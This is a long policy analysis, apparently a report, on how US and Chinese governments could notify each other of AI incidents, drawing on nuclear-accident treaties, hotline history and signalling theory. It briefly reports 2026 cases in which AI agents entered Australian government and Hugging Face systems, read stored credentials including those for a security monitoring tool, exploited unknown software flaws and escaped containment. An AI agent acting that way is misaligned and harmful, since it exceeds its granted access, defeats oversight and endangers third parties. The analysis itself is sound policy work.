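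Even a prompt report to a government does not oblige that government to tell another. Under SB 53, California may pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and the relevant state agencies, but it doesn't have to, and the list includes no foreign government. California's first public annual report, due on 1 January 2027 according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, will give only anonymised and aggregated information, so a foreign ministry could not match an entry to an intrusion on its own network.

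OpenAI wrote to Services Australia directly, without having to involve Washington. A company that found its agent inside a Chinese ministry's network would have good reason to go to its own government first, because writing to Beijing on its own could expose it to accusations at home of helping a rival. Officials who had not run the system, and might not understand what it had done, would then decide whether to notify Beijing. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes.

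### When an incident is worth a message

In principle, a government should notify when the chance of misreading, multiplied by the harm that misreading would cause, exceeds the cost of disclosure:

*p × H > C*

Here *p* is the chance that the other state, if it hears nothing, mistakes the event for an attack. *H* is the harm that would follow if it did, and *C* is what the sender loses by speaking. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that *H* is 1,000 and *C* is 5. In a quiet month, *p* might be one in a thousand. The left side is then 1, so silence is the better choice. During a confrontation over Taiwan, *p* might be one in fifty. The left side is then 20, so sending a message is the better choice, even for the same intrusion with the same damage.

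A notification threshold based only on damage would miss incidents like the Medicare intrusion, which did almost no damage but involved a government system. Unexplained entry into such a system can look like espionage. An AI agent that caused large losses at a private retailer might worry a foreign ministry much less.

The rule also shows why governments would notify too rarely without an agreement. The sender bears all of *C*, while much of *H* falls on the other state and on third countries. The sender must also guess *p*, which depends on how the event looks to another government. A message reduces the danger only as far as the recipient believes it, so if it would remove only half the risk of misreading, the left side should be halved. An agreed list of triggers reduces the guesswork by relying on facts that officials can check, such as what kind of system an agent entered and whether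 the agent is still active.

American experts have suggested several triggers to VOA:

- Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. His example was an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
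- Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separated accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. If an incident affected nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure, she said, word of it should quickly reach both leaders.

These proposals would have treated the two cases of 2026 differently if the cases had crossed the Pacific. Triolo's trigger would have required a message about both. Chan's would probably have required none, since no hospital closed and nobody reported large losses. Sisson's division would put both among accidents during research, below the level that leaders need to hear about at once. But Hugging Face could not have applied her categories on 16 July, because it did not yet know whether the incident was an accident or an attack. A trigger that depends on intent is hard to use in the first days. Triolo's depends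 only on whether an agent got in, which the victim can often establish by itself.

AI agents probe websites constantly, and many cases of unauthorised access are trivial, so a rule that required governments to report every case would produce too many messages. The two governments have not published a definition of an incident, and they would have to decide how many messages they are willing to read.

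### Too many alerts

False alarms can easily outnumber the serious events that a government's filter catches. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 200 events a year come to a government's attention and 4 of them are serious enough to matter to the other state. If the filter, whether software or a team of analysts, catches 90% of the serious events and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it will produce about 20 false alarms a year and catch an average of 3.6 serious events.

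The filter then passes on an average of 3.6 serious events (90% of 4) and 19.6 others (10% of 196). The other government receives about 23 notices a year, of which only about 16% concern serious events. The share is this low, even though the filter sorts 90% of events correctly, because ordinary events far outnumber serious ones.

Catching every serious event would raise the share of notices that matter only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to about 65%. A second check could also help. If a separate team reviewed the 23 notices independently, with the same error rates as the first filter, about five would remain and 62% of them would matter. But the second check would take time, and the two filters together would miss almost a fifth of the serious events, instead of the tenth missed by the first filter alone.

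Services Australia had set up its inbox for tips from anyone who thought they had found a flaw, so checking it once a day was sensible. OpenAI's email waited with the rest and then had to go through validation before anyone treated it as an incident. An AI incident channel that carried 20 unimportant notices a year would not be overloaded, but its duty officers would learn to expect the next one to be unimportant too.

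The two governments could separate urgent messages from routine ones. A notification centre could send a regular list of minor intrusions in a fixed format, and telephone only when an agent was still active or had entered a military or critical system. The routine list would also show each side how the other classifies events, which would help when an urgent message arrived.

### What Chernobyl led states to agree

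The closest precedent among treaties on cross-border accidents is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It grew out of the Soviet Union's silence after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive contamination from outside the plant. Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation, but Soviet television did not announce the accident until that evening. By then the fallout had been spreading for more than two days, and governments downwind had lost time they could have used to check food and advise their citizens. States adopted the convention on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it came into force a month later.

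The convention applies when an accident at a civil or other listed nuclear facility or activity releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or could cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It sets no radiation threshold, so the state where the accident happens has to judge, but that state must act on a possibility without waiting for harm to occur abroad. By comparison, most of SB 53's categories apply only after somebody has been hurt.

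The state must then notify "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. The first message gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. Further information follows as it becomes available:

- the facility or activity involved;
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop;
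- the general characteristics of the release, including its quantity and composition as far as possible;
- weather and water conditions that affect where the material will go;
- monitoring results and the protective measures taken or planned.

The word "assumed" lets a government report before it has finished investigating and correct itself later, as OpenAI did publicly when it revised its account of the Hugging Face attack several times. The convention also requires each state to name a point of contact that is continuously available, and requires a notifying state to answer requests for further information promptly, as far as reasonably practicable. The US and Chinese governments are both parties to the convention, but they have published no such terms for AI.

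An AI version could use a similar trigger, requiring notification when an AI system has entered, or is likely to enter, networks in another state where this could affect safety or look like an attack. But the nuclear convention works better because other countries can detect fallout and use its composition and the wind to help trace its source, so a government that conceals a large release can expect its neighbours to find out. AI incidents can be harder to detect and trace. The Medicare agent set off no alarm in Australia, and the Australian government learned of it only because OpenAI wrote to it. Hugging Face saw the intrusion into its systems but could not trace it to its source. A state or company that stays silent after an AI incident therefore has a better chance of never being identified than the Soviet Union had after Chernobyl in 1986.

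The convention also makes notification voluntary for accidents involving nuclear weapons, the cases closest to war, although the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union already covered some of these. If an AI incident channel followed the same pattern, it would work best for commercial systems and provide the least information about military ones.

### Why the owner may stay silent

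The two cases show the drawbacks of reporting that make up *C*. One is that a report exposes the sender's weaknesses. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents had read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The agents had also exploited previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and a rival could use details of such flaws in an attack of its own.

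Liability also discourages early disclosure. Hugging Face had complained to the police before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. By late August the Alabama attorney general had issued a subpoena, other states had asked OpenAI to preserve documents, and California's attorney general had announced his own investigation. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, but that does not settle who pays. A company lawyer who has watched this will advise confirming every fact before telling anyone. A government that admits a system under its control entered another country's networks invites a demand for compensation or a public apology.

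A notice can also reveal what the sender's technology can do. OpenAI could not explain the attack without disclosing that it had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved. It limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and withheld some quantities to protect its intellectual property. American officials would worry more about Beijing learning such details, because much of the competition between the two countries is over these capabilities.

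The victim may also want to keep the incident quiet. On 18 September, before most of the Australian government knew about the Medicare intrusion, the security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Officials worried that the company might announce the breach before the government was ready.

No one knows how many incidents stay hidden. In July KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic, another American developer, had disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers did not prove that their models had not. Within weeks Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked into real systems during a test. Mission Local, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and that the company had not disclosed it. The companies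 made these admissions after one victim had gone public and the subject was already in the news.

Protecting the information in a report could reduce some of these risks. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. According to CalMatters (2025), companies can have details they call trade secrets removed even from what legislators see. These protections make a report less likely to expose weaknesses and capabilities, but they do less to limit liability, because the attorney general can receive the same report and the law gives no immunity for what it describes. Lawyers would have less reason to delay if prosecutors could not use the report itself as evidence but could still investigate the incident by other means. However, the public would learn less, since almost everything known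 about the two cases comes from documents that a confidential system would have kept closed.

Protection is much weaker between rival states, because no court can punish a government for misusing a warning. The 1986 convention lets a state mark information as confidential, which works well enough for weather data and reactor conditions. But a promise not to exploit a software flaw would be almost impossible to check, so the sender's real protection is to leave the flaw out of the warning.

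The first message does not need technical details of the flaw. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was a good message, though it was sent to a poor address. In it, OpenAI described in general terms what the model had been able to do and which kinds of files it had read, reported that a review had found no sign of access to patient records or of continuing access, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A government could send another government the same information within an hour of learning it, adding whether it had stopped the agent and whom to call. Specialists could exchange the technical details once the software's maker had repaired the flaw. Triolo thought that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

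## Why calls go unanswered

A government's warning can fail because nobody answers, because the official who answers has no authority to act on the message or even discuss it, or because the other government has deliberately cut the line to show its anger. These failures need different remedies, since a spare circuit won't help an official who is waiting for orders, and a well-chosen official can't use a line that the leadership has closed.

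### The US–China lines of 1998 and 2008

Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in October 1997 to set up a direct telephone line between their offices. Their governments signed the agreement in April 1998, and the leaders first used the line a month later, to discuss India's nuclear tests. A second line, the Defense Telephone Link, connects the two defence ministries under an agreement signed in February 2008.

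Both lines carry voice, unlike the Washington–Moscow line of 1963, which carried text. A recipient can read a text message without agreeing to speak to the sender, but a telephone conversation needs the recipient's consent. In practice, one side asks for a call and waits for the other to accept.

Chinese officials have often kept their American counterparts waiting. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, and Jiang did not take Clinton's call until 14 May. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, said in 2021 that the couple of times Americans had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

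### The collision off Hainan

At about nine in the morning on 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese military airfield without permission, and Chinese forces detained its 24 crew members.

After a US and a Chinese aircraft collided in 2001, Washington could not find out what had happened to the American crew. An American diplomat recalls in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) that this was what officials most wanted to know, and that they needed direct contact with the Chinese to learn it. The collision was the lead story on CNN by about noon in Beijing, but an assistant foreign minister, Zhou Wenzhong, did not meet the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, until that evening, roughly twelve hours after the collision. American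 officials did not see the crew until 3 April. Secretary of State Colin Powell said this should have happened earlier, PBS (2001) reported.

The two governments gave incompatible accounts. The United States said that the fighter had hit the slower EP-3 in international airspace and that the EP-3's crew had made an emergency landing. China demanded an apology and said that the EP-3 had turned into the fighter and then entered Chinese airspace illegally.

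China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, was in Nice on the first day, by his own account, which may explain part of the early silence. But that silence does not explain why China held the crew for 11 days. Prueher was soon speaking to Washington every night, and American officials told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that by Friday 6 April they had the wording that would end the standoff. It took five more days to persuade the Chinese that Washington would offer nothing further.

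The result was the *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* (Prueher, 2001), dated 11 April. It used the words "very sorry" twice, once for the pilot's death and once for the plane's entry into Chinese airspace and its landing. China could present this as an apology, while the United States could say it had not accepted blame for the collision.

### The notice that stopped at a ministry

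In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists were preparing to launch a research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries weeks in advance, but the foreign ministry in Moscow did not pass the notice to the Russian early-warning radar crews who needed it.

On 25 January those crews saw a large rocket climbing off the Norwegian coast. It looked like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal he could have used to authorise a launch. Within minutes the radar crews could tell the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it fell near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after lift-off. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Some specialists doubt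 that Russia came close to retaliating, but they accept that the notice never reached the radar crews.

The Norwegians sent an accurate message early, to the correct government, and had no reason to think it had gone astray. But a foreign ministry doesn't command radar stations, and without a standing instruction to forward such notices, a diplomat may just file them. OpenAI's email to Services Australia in September 2026 was similarly delayed in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

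### Taiwan, the balloon and the restoration of contacts

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August China's foreign ministry announced countermeasures, saying she had made the visit despite China's strong opposition. It cancelled talks between regional commanders, annual talks on defence policy, and meetings on safety at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* describes this as the suspension of the hotline, but the ministry's list contained only meetings. The telephone link still existed, and the two defence ministers met in Cambodia that November.

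On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. The Pentagon said that it had asked immediately afterwards for a secure call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and that China had declined. On 9 February China's defence ministry said it had refused the call because the United States, by shooting down the balloon, had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation.

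China said the balloon was a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. If that was true, China had a strong interest in convincing the Pentagon of it, but Chinese officials gave the explanation in public and refused the private call. A government could similarly refuse to discuss an accident involving an AI agent from its country. If the affected country hit back, for example by disabling the servers the agent was using, the agent's government might treat that response as the offence.

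Contacts stayed mostly frozen for another nine months. Xi Jinping refused Secretary of State Antony Blinken's proposal to restore the military channels in June 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Substantive’ talks between US, Chinese militaries must resume, Pentagon official says*. China also objected to American sanctions on Li Shangfu, who was by then its defence minister. It dismissed him in October. A defence ministry spokesman denied that China was refusing to communicate and said the two militaries had kept up candid exchanges through diplomatic channels. Ely Ratner, the Pentagon official responsible for the region, answered that diplomats could not replace direct contact between commanders.

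Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. The two countries' military chiefs spoke in December. Austin and China's new defense minister, Dong Jun, did not speak until 16 April 2024, as Noah Robertson reported in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (2024). Regional commanders did not speak until September 2024. In November 2024 Dong declined to meet Austin in Laos, and China blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called it the first breakdown in a year.

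### The Korean lines

North and South Korea have had direct telephone lines since 1971. South Korean officials normally call at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. each day, so they learn within hours if the North stops answering. The table lists recent interruptions.

| North Korea stopped answering | What had happened | Calls resumed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Seoul had shut the jointly run Kaesong industrial park after a nuclear test and a rocket launch | January 2018 |
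| June 2020 | Activists in the South had sent leaflets across the border | July 2021 |
| August 2021 | South Korea and the United States had begun preparing for military exercises | October 2021 |
| April 2023 | The North gave no reason at the time | The line was still silent in 2025 |

North Korea loses little by closing a line, and it can later offer the reopening as a concession. In January 2018 the calls resumed just as the two sides began discussing whether the North would attend the Winter Olympics in the South. A closure does harm when something goes wrong before the line reopens. While the line was closed before those talks, officials at the border village of Panmunjom had to call out messages through a megaphone.

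North Korea has closed the lines for general political reasons, not because it had nothing to discuss. A government that does this tends to cut the channel when relations are bad, which is also when a misread accident would do the most harm.

### The call of 10 May 2025

The directors general of military operations of India and Pakistan have a dedicated line and normally speak every week. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025. India's director, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, later said that he had tried to reach his counterpart to explain the strikes and that the Pakistani side had rebuffed him.

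Three days of fighting followed. According to India's foreign ministry, the Pakistani High Commission in Delhi asked at 12:37 p.m. on 10 May for the two officers to speak. Pakistan had at first been unable to connect the hotline for technical reasons. The officers spoke at 3:35 p.m. and agreed to stop all firing and military action on land, at sea and in the air from 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire then held.

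Accounts differ on how much the line contributed. Pakistan thanked the United States for mediating, while India insisted that the two militaries had settled the matter directly. Either way, both governments had reasons to stop by 10 May, and the line let them quickly agree on a time and wording. The same officers had the same line on 7 May, but it achieved nothing. When the equipment failed on 10 May, the embassy provided another route, with a delay of about three hours.

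The officers at each end could also pass orders to their forces, and their governments had authorized them to conclude an agreement. A finance minister would first have had to find someone with that authority.

### The argument that a channel encourages risk

Chinese officials have a substantive objection to crisis channels. American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, and if a reliable line makes a collision less likely to lead to war, those operations become less risky and the United States can carry out more of them. American observers often compare this to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu said the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from waters and airspace near China.

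The objection has continued since contacts resumed. After talks on maritime safety in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese military agreed that communication could prevent miscalculation but also condemned "close-in reconnaissance", according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026). American surveillance flights had resumed almost as soon as the EP-3's crew was free, according to Tang's account of the 2001 crisis, so from Beijing's point of view the settlement had not removed the cause of the incident.

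The argument can be put in figures. The expected number of incidents that escalate in a year is

*N × a × e*

where *N* is the number of operations, *a* is the chance that any one of them leads to an accident, and *e* is the chance that an accident escalates. With 100 operations, an accident in one in a hundred and escalation in one in ten of those, the result is 0.1. A channel that halved *e* would cut this to 0.05. The United States would have to double its operations, or fly them twice as dangerously, to cancel the gain. The numbers are invented, but they show how large the effect would have to be for a channel to make war more likely.

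The United States replies that these operations do not depend on the channel. Austin told the same Singapore conference that dialogue was a necessity, not a reward. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has since said it wants military communication to last "regardless of broader strategic dynamics". American flights and patrols continued in 2022 and 2023 while most contacts were frozen, which gives the American claim some support. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Those figures cannot show how many operations the United States would have carried out with better contacts, but they suggest that withholding a channel does little to keep American aircraft away.

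Washington and Beijing could accept the same estimate of the danger and still disagree about the channel. Washington regards the operations as lawful and wants to reduce *e*, while Beijing regards them as harmful in themselves and wants to reduce *N*. Beijing may therefore reasonably see fear of an accident as useful pressure.

The Chinese argument is weaker for AI incidents. American companies respond mainly to customers, competitors and courts. Few would test dangerous agents more freely, as a Chinese official might predict, just because the Treasury could call Beijing to smooth over the results. Chinese companies also run agents, so both governments could need the benefit of the doubt.

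### Who may speak for China

Another explanation for the silence is the Communist Party's control of China's military, rather than bargaining. The armed forces answer to the Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. An officer who took an unexpected call from the Pentagon would have to say something before the leadership had decided China's position, and a wrong sentence could end a career, so it's safer not to pick up.

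Putting senior officials on the line does not solve this. The US defence secretary is directly below the president in the chain of command, but China's defence minister mainly handles the military's foreign relations and does not command its forces. In August 2026 Politico reported that China had rebuffed attempts by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, to arrange a visit, partly because no Chinese post corresponded to his. The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin, who relayed the report, said he could not tell whether it was true. The 2023 agreement dealt with the mismatch better by including calls between regional commanders, who do command ships and aircraft.

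The length of a silence is a clue to its cause. An official who is waiting for instructions should become reachable once the leadership has decided, so a delay of hours, as on 1 April 2001, fits the institutional explanation. A freeze in contacts of more than a year better fits a political decision. The balloon case was probably political too, because China cited American conduct as its reason. But during the first hours, the caller cannot tell the two causes apart. An American president could mistake a Chinese officer's lack of instructions for a refusal, or even for a sign that China was preparing to fight.

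The party system is only part of the explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) records speculation at the time that the military was driving China's response, but also stresses the role of Jiang and his diplomats. Outsiders could not be sure who was deciding. A foreign government calling Washington in 2026 could also struggle to tell who is deciding.

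### The military talks of November 2026

The two militaries have been trying to improve their own channels. In November 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he and Dong had agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and deescalate" problems. Hürriyet Daily News' *US seeks to reboot military channels with China* noted that such channels had existed for years but at times fallen out of use. In December, Pentagon officials repeated their support for a wider range of communications, according to the Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025).

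The U.S.-China working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. According to the Pentagon's statement, as relayed in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the two sides agreed on the importance of "practical communication measures to reduce risks" and discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of a bureau in the Chinese military's office for international cooperation.

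Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports the Chinese defence ministry's answer to a question on 13 November. Its spokesperson, Chen Xi, said the two sides had discussed how to carry out what their presidents had agreed, strengthen communication and avoid miscalculation. The Chinese account starts with the leaders' decision, while the American one starts with the tools. We would expect this difference if Chinese officers need political approval before they can discuss procedures. Neither account mentions AI.

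They also describe the meeting differently. The Pentagon calls it annual, Chen called it the fourth, and UA.News reported it as the first. The two militaries had already met by video under a slightly different name on 28 and 29 October 2020, according to Defense-Aerospace (2020), so this was not the first. If Chen was counting from then, the group has met four times in six years. The 2020 delegations included staff from the regional commands whose forces meet at sea, while the 2026 statements name only two policy officials.

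The memorandum on crisis communication that China announced in September remains vague. Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* noted that the announcement did not describe the mechanism and that the American statements after the summit did not mention it. Later in November, the two militaries held their regular talks on maritime safety in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These meetings show that contacts are working for now, in a year when the two presidents met three times before December, but contacts were also working in July 2022.

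### Who would answer a call about AI

The finance officials who lead the AI talks, Bessent and He Lifeng, could not judge whether a record of an agent's commands was genuine, and neither could order a company or military unit to shut the agent down. The specialists who could do so would need permission to talk to foreigners, which in China might require a decision by higher officials.

Beijing also has doubts about Washington. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, as saying of the Chinese leadership that "they don't really know who they can talk to". She was referring to the open dispute between Bessent and Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department over how quickly to restrict exports of Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had complained that Commerce was too slow. Bessent, who leads the AI talks, is thus also pressing for tighter limits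 on China's access to AI chips.

If Bessent telephoned He to say that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese bank by mistake, He would want to know whether the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies agreed, and whether Commerce was about to announce new restrictions. Guo also thought the chance of AI safety talks had probably shrunk since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Her view is one analyst's reading of Beijing, and neither government has publicly confirmed it.

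The AI incident channel is easy to cut because it is tied to trade. Washington tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. If the tariff truce collapses, suspending a channel that finance officials run would be a visible protest that required little sacrifice, as cancelling military talks was in 2022.

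### Tests, duty officers and receipts

With hourly tests like those on the 1963 line, a fault goes unnoticed for half an hour on average, compared with about two weeks with monthly tests. Tests also give officials some practice in dealing with each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for the two capitals to get into the habit of talking before they face an AI crisis. The Korean lines show a drawback, which is that a daily call can give one side a daily opportunity to refuse, although the caller then learns of the refusal before an emergency.

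Duty officers would resolve much of the confusion about whom to call. Each government should designate a post staffed around the clock, rather than a person, because individuals change jobs and fall from favour. The officer must be able to wake a decision-maker and must know which agencies to tell. Otherwise, the post would repeat the mistake of 1995, when a warning reached the wrong office and was not passed on to the people who needed it.

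Automatic acknowledgement suits the Chinese system best. Software can confirm that a message has arrived without any official taking a position on its contents, so nobody has to wait for the leadership. The sender would then know that silence was not a technical fault. But a receipt from the foreign ministry in Moscow would have falsely reassured Norway in 1995. A better system would also require the duty officer to confirm which office now has the message and when it arrived there. Text would work better than voice, since both confirmations could go out before either side was ready to talk.

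None of these measures can stop a leader from cutting off the channel. The two governments could make that less tempting by keeping AI notifications separate from military visits and trade negotiations, and by agreeing in writing to continue them during disputes. When Russia suspended the New START nuclear arms treaty in 2023, it stopped sending the notifications the treaty required but said it would keep announcing ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Russia still wanted the United States to recognise a test launch as a test. Similarly, AI notifications are more likely to continue during a dispute if both governments believe that sending them protects the sender.

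## Why a true message may not be believed

Suppose an AI agent from one country breaks into a power company in another, and the first country's government quickly sends a message saying it was an accident. The receiving government has to decide how to respond without being able to tell from the message whether it is true, because a government that had ordered the intrusion and wanted to delay a response would send the same message.

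Economists call such a message cheap talk. The sender gives up nothing by sending it, and a liar can send it as easily as an honest party. Cheap talk can still inform the receiver, but how much depends on how far the two sides want the same outcome.

### How much a costless message can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. The paper shows that the sender will not reveal the exact truth, only which of several ranges it falls in. The closer the two sides' preferences, the more the receiver can learn.

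Suppose the seriousness of an incident is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The receiver wants to match its response to the seriousness, but the sender always wants a response 10 points milder. If the receiver believed exact figures, a sender with an incident of 60 would report 50, so the receiver stops believing exact figures. The sender can then credibly send at most two different messages, "minor" for anything below 70 and "serious" for anything above. The receiver answers them with responses of 35 and 85, the midpoints of the two ranges. The cutoff is 70 because a sender with an incident of exactly 70 wants a response of 60, halfway between 35 and 85, and so has no reason to prefer either message. If the sender wanted a response 25 or more points milder, the receiver could learn nothing from even these two messages.

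*Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, covers two extreme cases. A sender can reveal everything and be believed if its interests are identical to the receiver's, but the receiver learns nothing if their interests are directly opposed. Two governments would be somewhere between these cases after an AI accident. Both want to avoid a war, but the sender also wants to escape blame and the receiver wants to keep its right to retaliate.

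The political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to crises in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). States know more than their rivals about their own strength and willingness to fight, and they have reasons to misrepresent both. In his model, one state announces what it would fight for before the other decides how much to take. If a tough announcement earned better treatment, every state would make one, so the other side ignores it. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

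Fearon's solution is a signal that a bluffing state would not want to send, such as mobilising troops or making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Such signals can themselves raise the risk of war. A government trying to prove that it is not attacking instead needs a step that would do little harm to an innocent state but a lot to an attacker.

The receiver's existing beliefs also affect whether a message is believed. Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that decision-makers fit new information to what they already think, especially when the information is ambiguous. He cited an experiment in which people took longer to recognise playing cards with the colours reversed, and at first sometimes mistook them for normal cards. Once they had partly confirmed a wrong guess, almost nothing changed their answer.

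Jervis did not regard fitting new evidence to an existing theory as simply irrational, since a rival may really be trying to deceive. Churchill interpreted each Nazi move to fit his own theory much as Chamberlain did, but Churchill's theory happened to be more accurate. A government that already suspects an attack could treat a quick, detailed explanation as a sign that the sender had prepared it in advance. Governments are therefore more likely to believe an explanation if they receive it before they have formed a theory.

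### What a denial and a piece of evidence are worth

The effect of a message depends on how often attackers would send it compared with innocent parties:

*odds of an attack afterwards = odds before × (share of attackers who would send it ÷ share of innocent parties who would send it)*

Suppose the receiver starts with a 50% chance that the event was a deliberate attack. It assumes that 90% of innocent parties and 60% of attackers would deny responsibility for an attack. A plain denial then lowers the chance to 40%. Now suppose that 90% of innocent parties, but only 10% of attackers, could supply evidence that the receiver can check. That evidence lowers the chance from 50% to 10%. The table also applies these assumptions to a more suspicious receiver.

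| What the receiver observes | Chance of attack, starting at 50% | Chance of attack, starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| A plain denial | 40% | 73% |
| No denial | 80% | 94% |
| Checkable evidence | 10% | 31% |
| No evidence, after a request for it | 90% | 97% |

The numbers are invented, but two results hold more widely. Failing to send a denial that everyone expects can do a lot of harm, even though sending it does little good. A suspicious receiver may still see a substantial risk after receiving good evidence, which is one reason to send warnings before a crisis raises suspicion.

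*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum with cheap talk at one end and, at the other, models in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Real messages usually fall between the two ends, and the record of older channels includes messages at several points along the continuum.

### June 1967

The first substantive message on the Washington–Moscow hotline arrived on 5 June 1967, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Israel had gone to war with its Arab neighbours that morning, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson. *Memorandum of Conversation*, written later by Nathaniel Davis, records the recollections of Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, who helped with the replies. Thompson recalled that the Russians asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine, because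 they wanted to be sure they were dealing with the president himself.

The reply reached Moscow within two minutes but caused a misunderstanding. American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Kosygin, who answered "Comrade Kosygin". According to Thompson, the message went out that way, and the Russians wondered whether Johnson was mocking them. The American record, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (Johnson, 1967), has "Chairman Kosygin", so the operators may have changed the address as they typed. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, was by chance at the Moscow end and guessed what had happened.

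On 6 June Egypt claimed that American carrier aircraft had joined the attacks on it. Johnson called this false in another *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, and said he hoped Kosygin would correct Cairo, since "you know where our carriers are". Soviet ships had been following the carriers since 2 June, and the American fleet reported that those ships could confirm the carriers had stayed at least 200 miles from Egypt, Syria and Israel. Johnson's denial was strong because Kosygin could check it against his own navy's reports.

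Moscow probably believed the American denial. A partly censored report in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* collection indicates that the Soviets were watching the fleets closely and that American and British aircraft had taken no part. The censors removed the words that would show whose judgement this was. Egypt still broke off relations with Washington that day.

Two days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and said that American aircraft were on their way only to investigate. Kosygin acknowledged the message and passed it at once to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, according to papers in the Jewish Virtual Library. Thompson thought the message had made a big impression on the Russians. Soviet forces could watch the aircraft, so Johnson would have quickly lost credibility if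 they had bombed Egypt.

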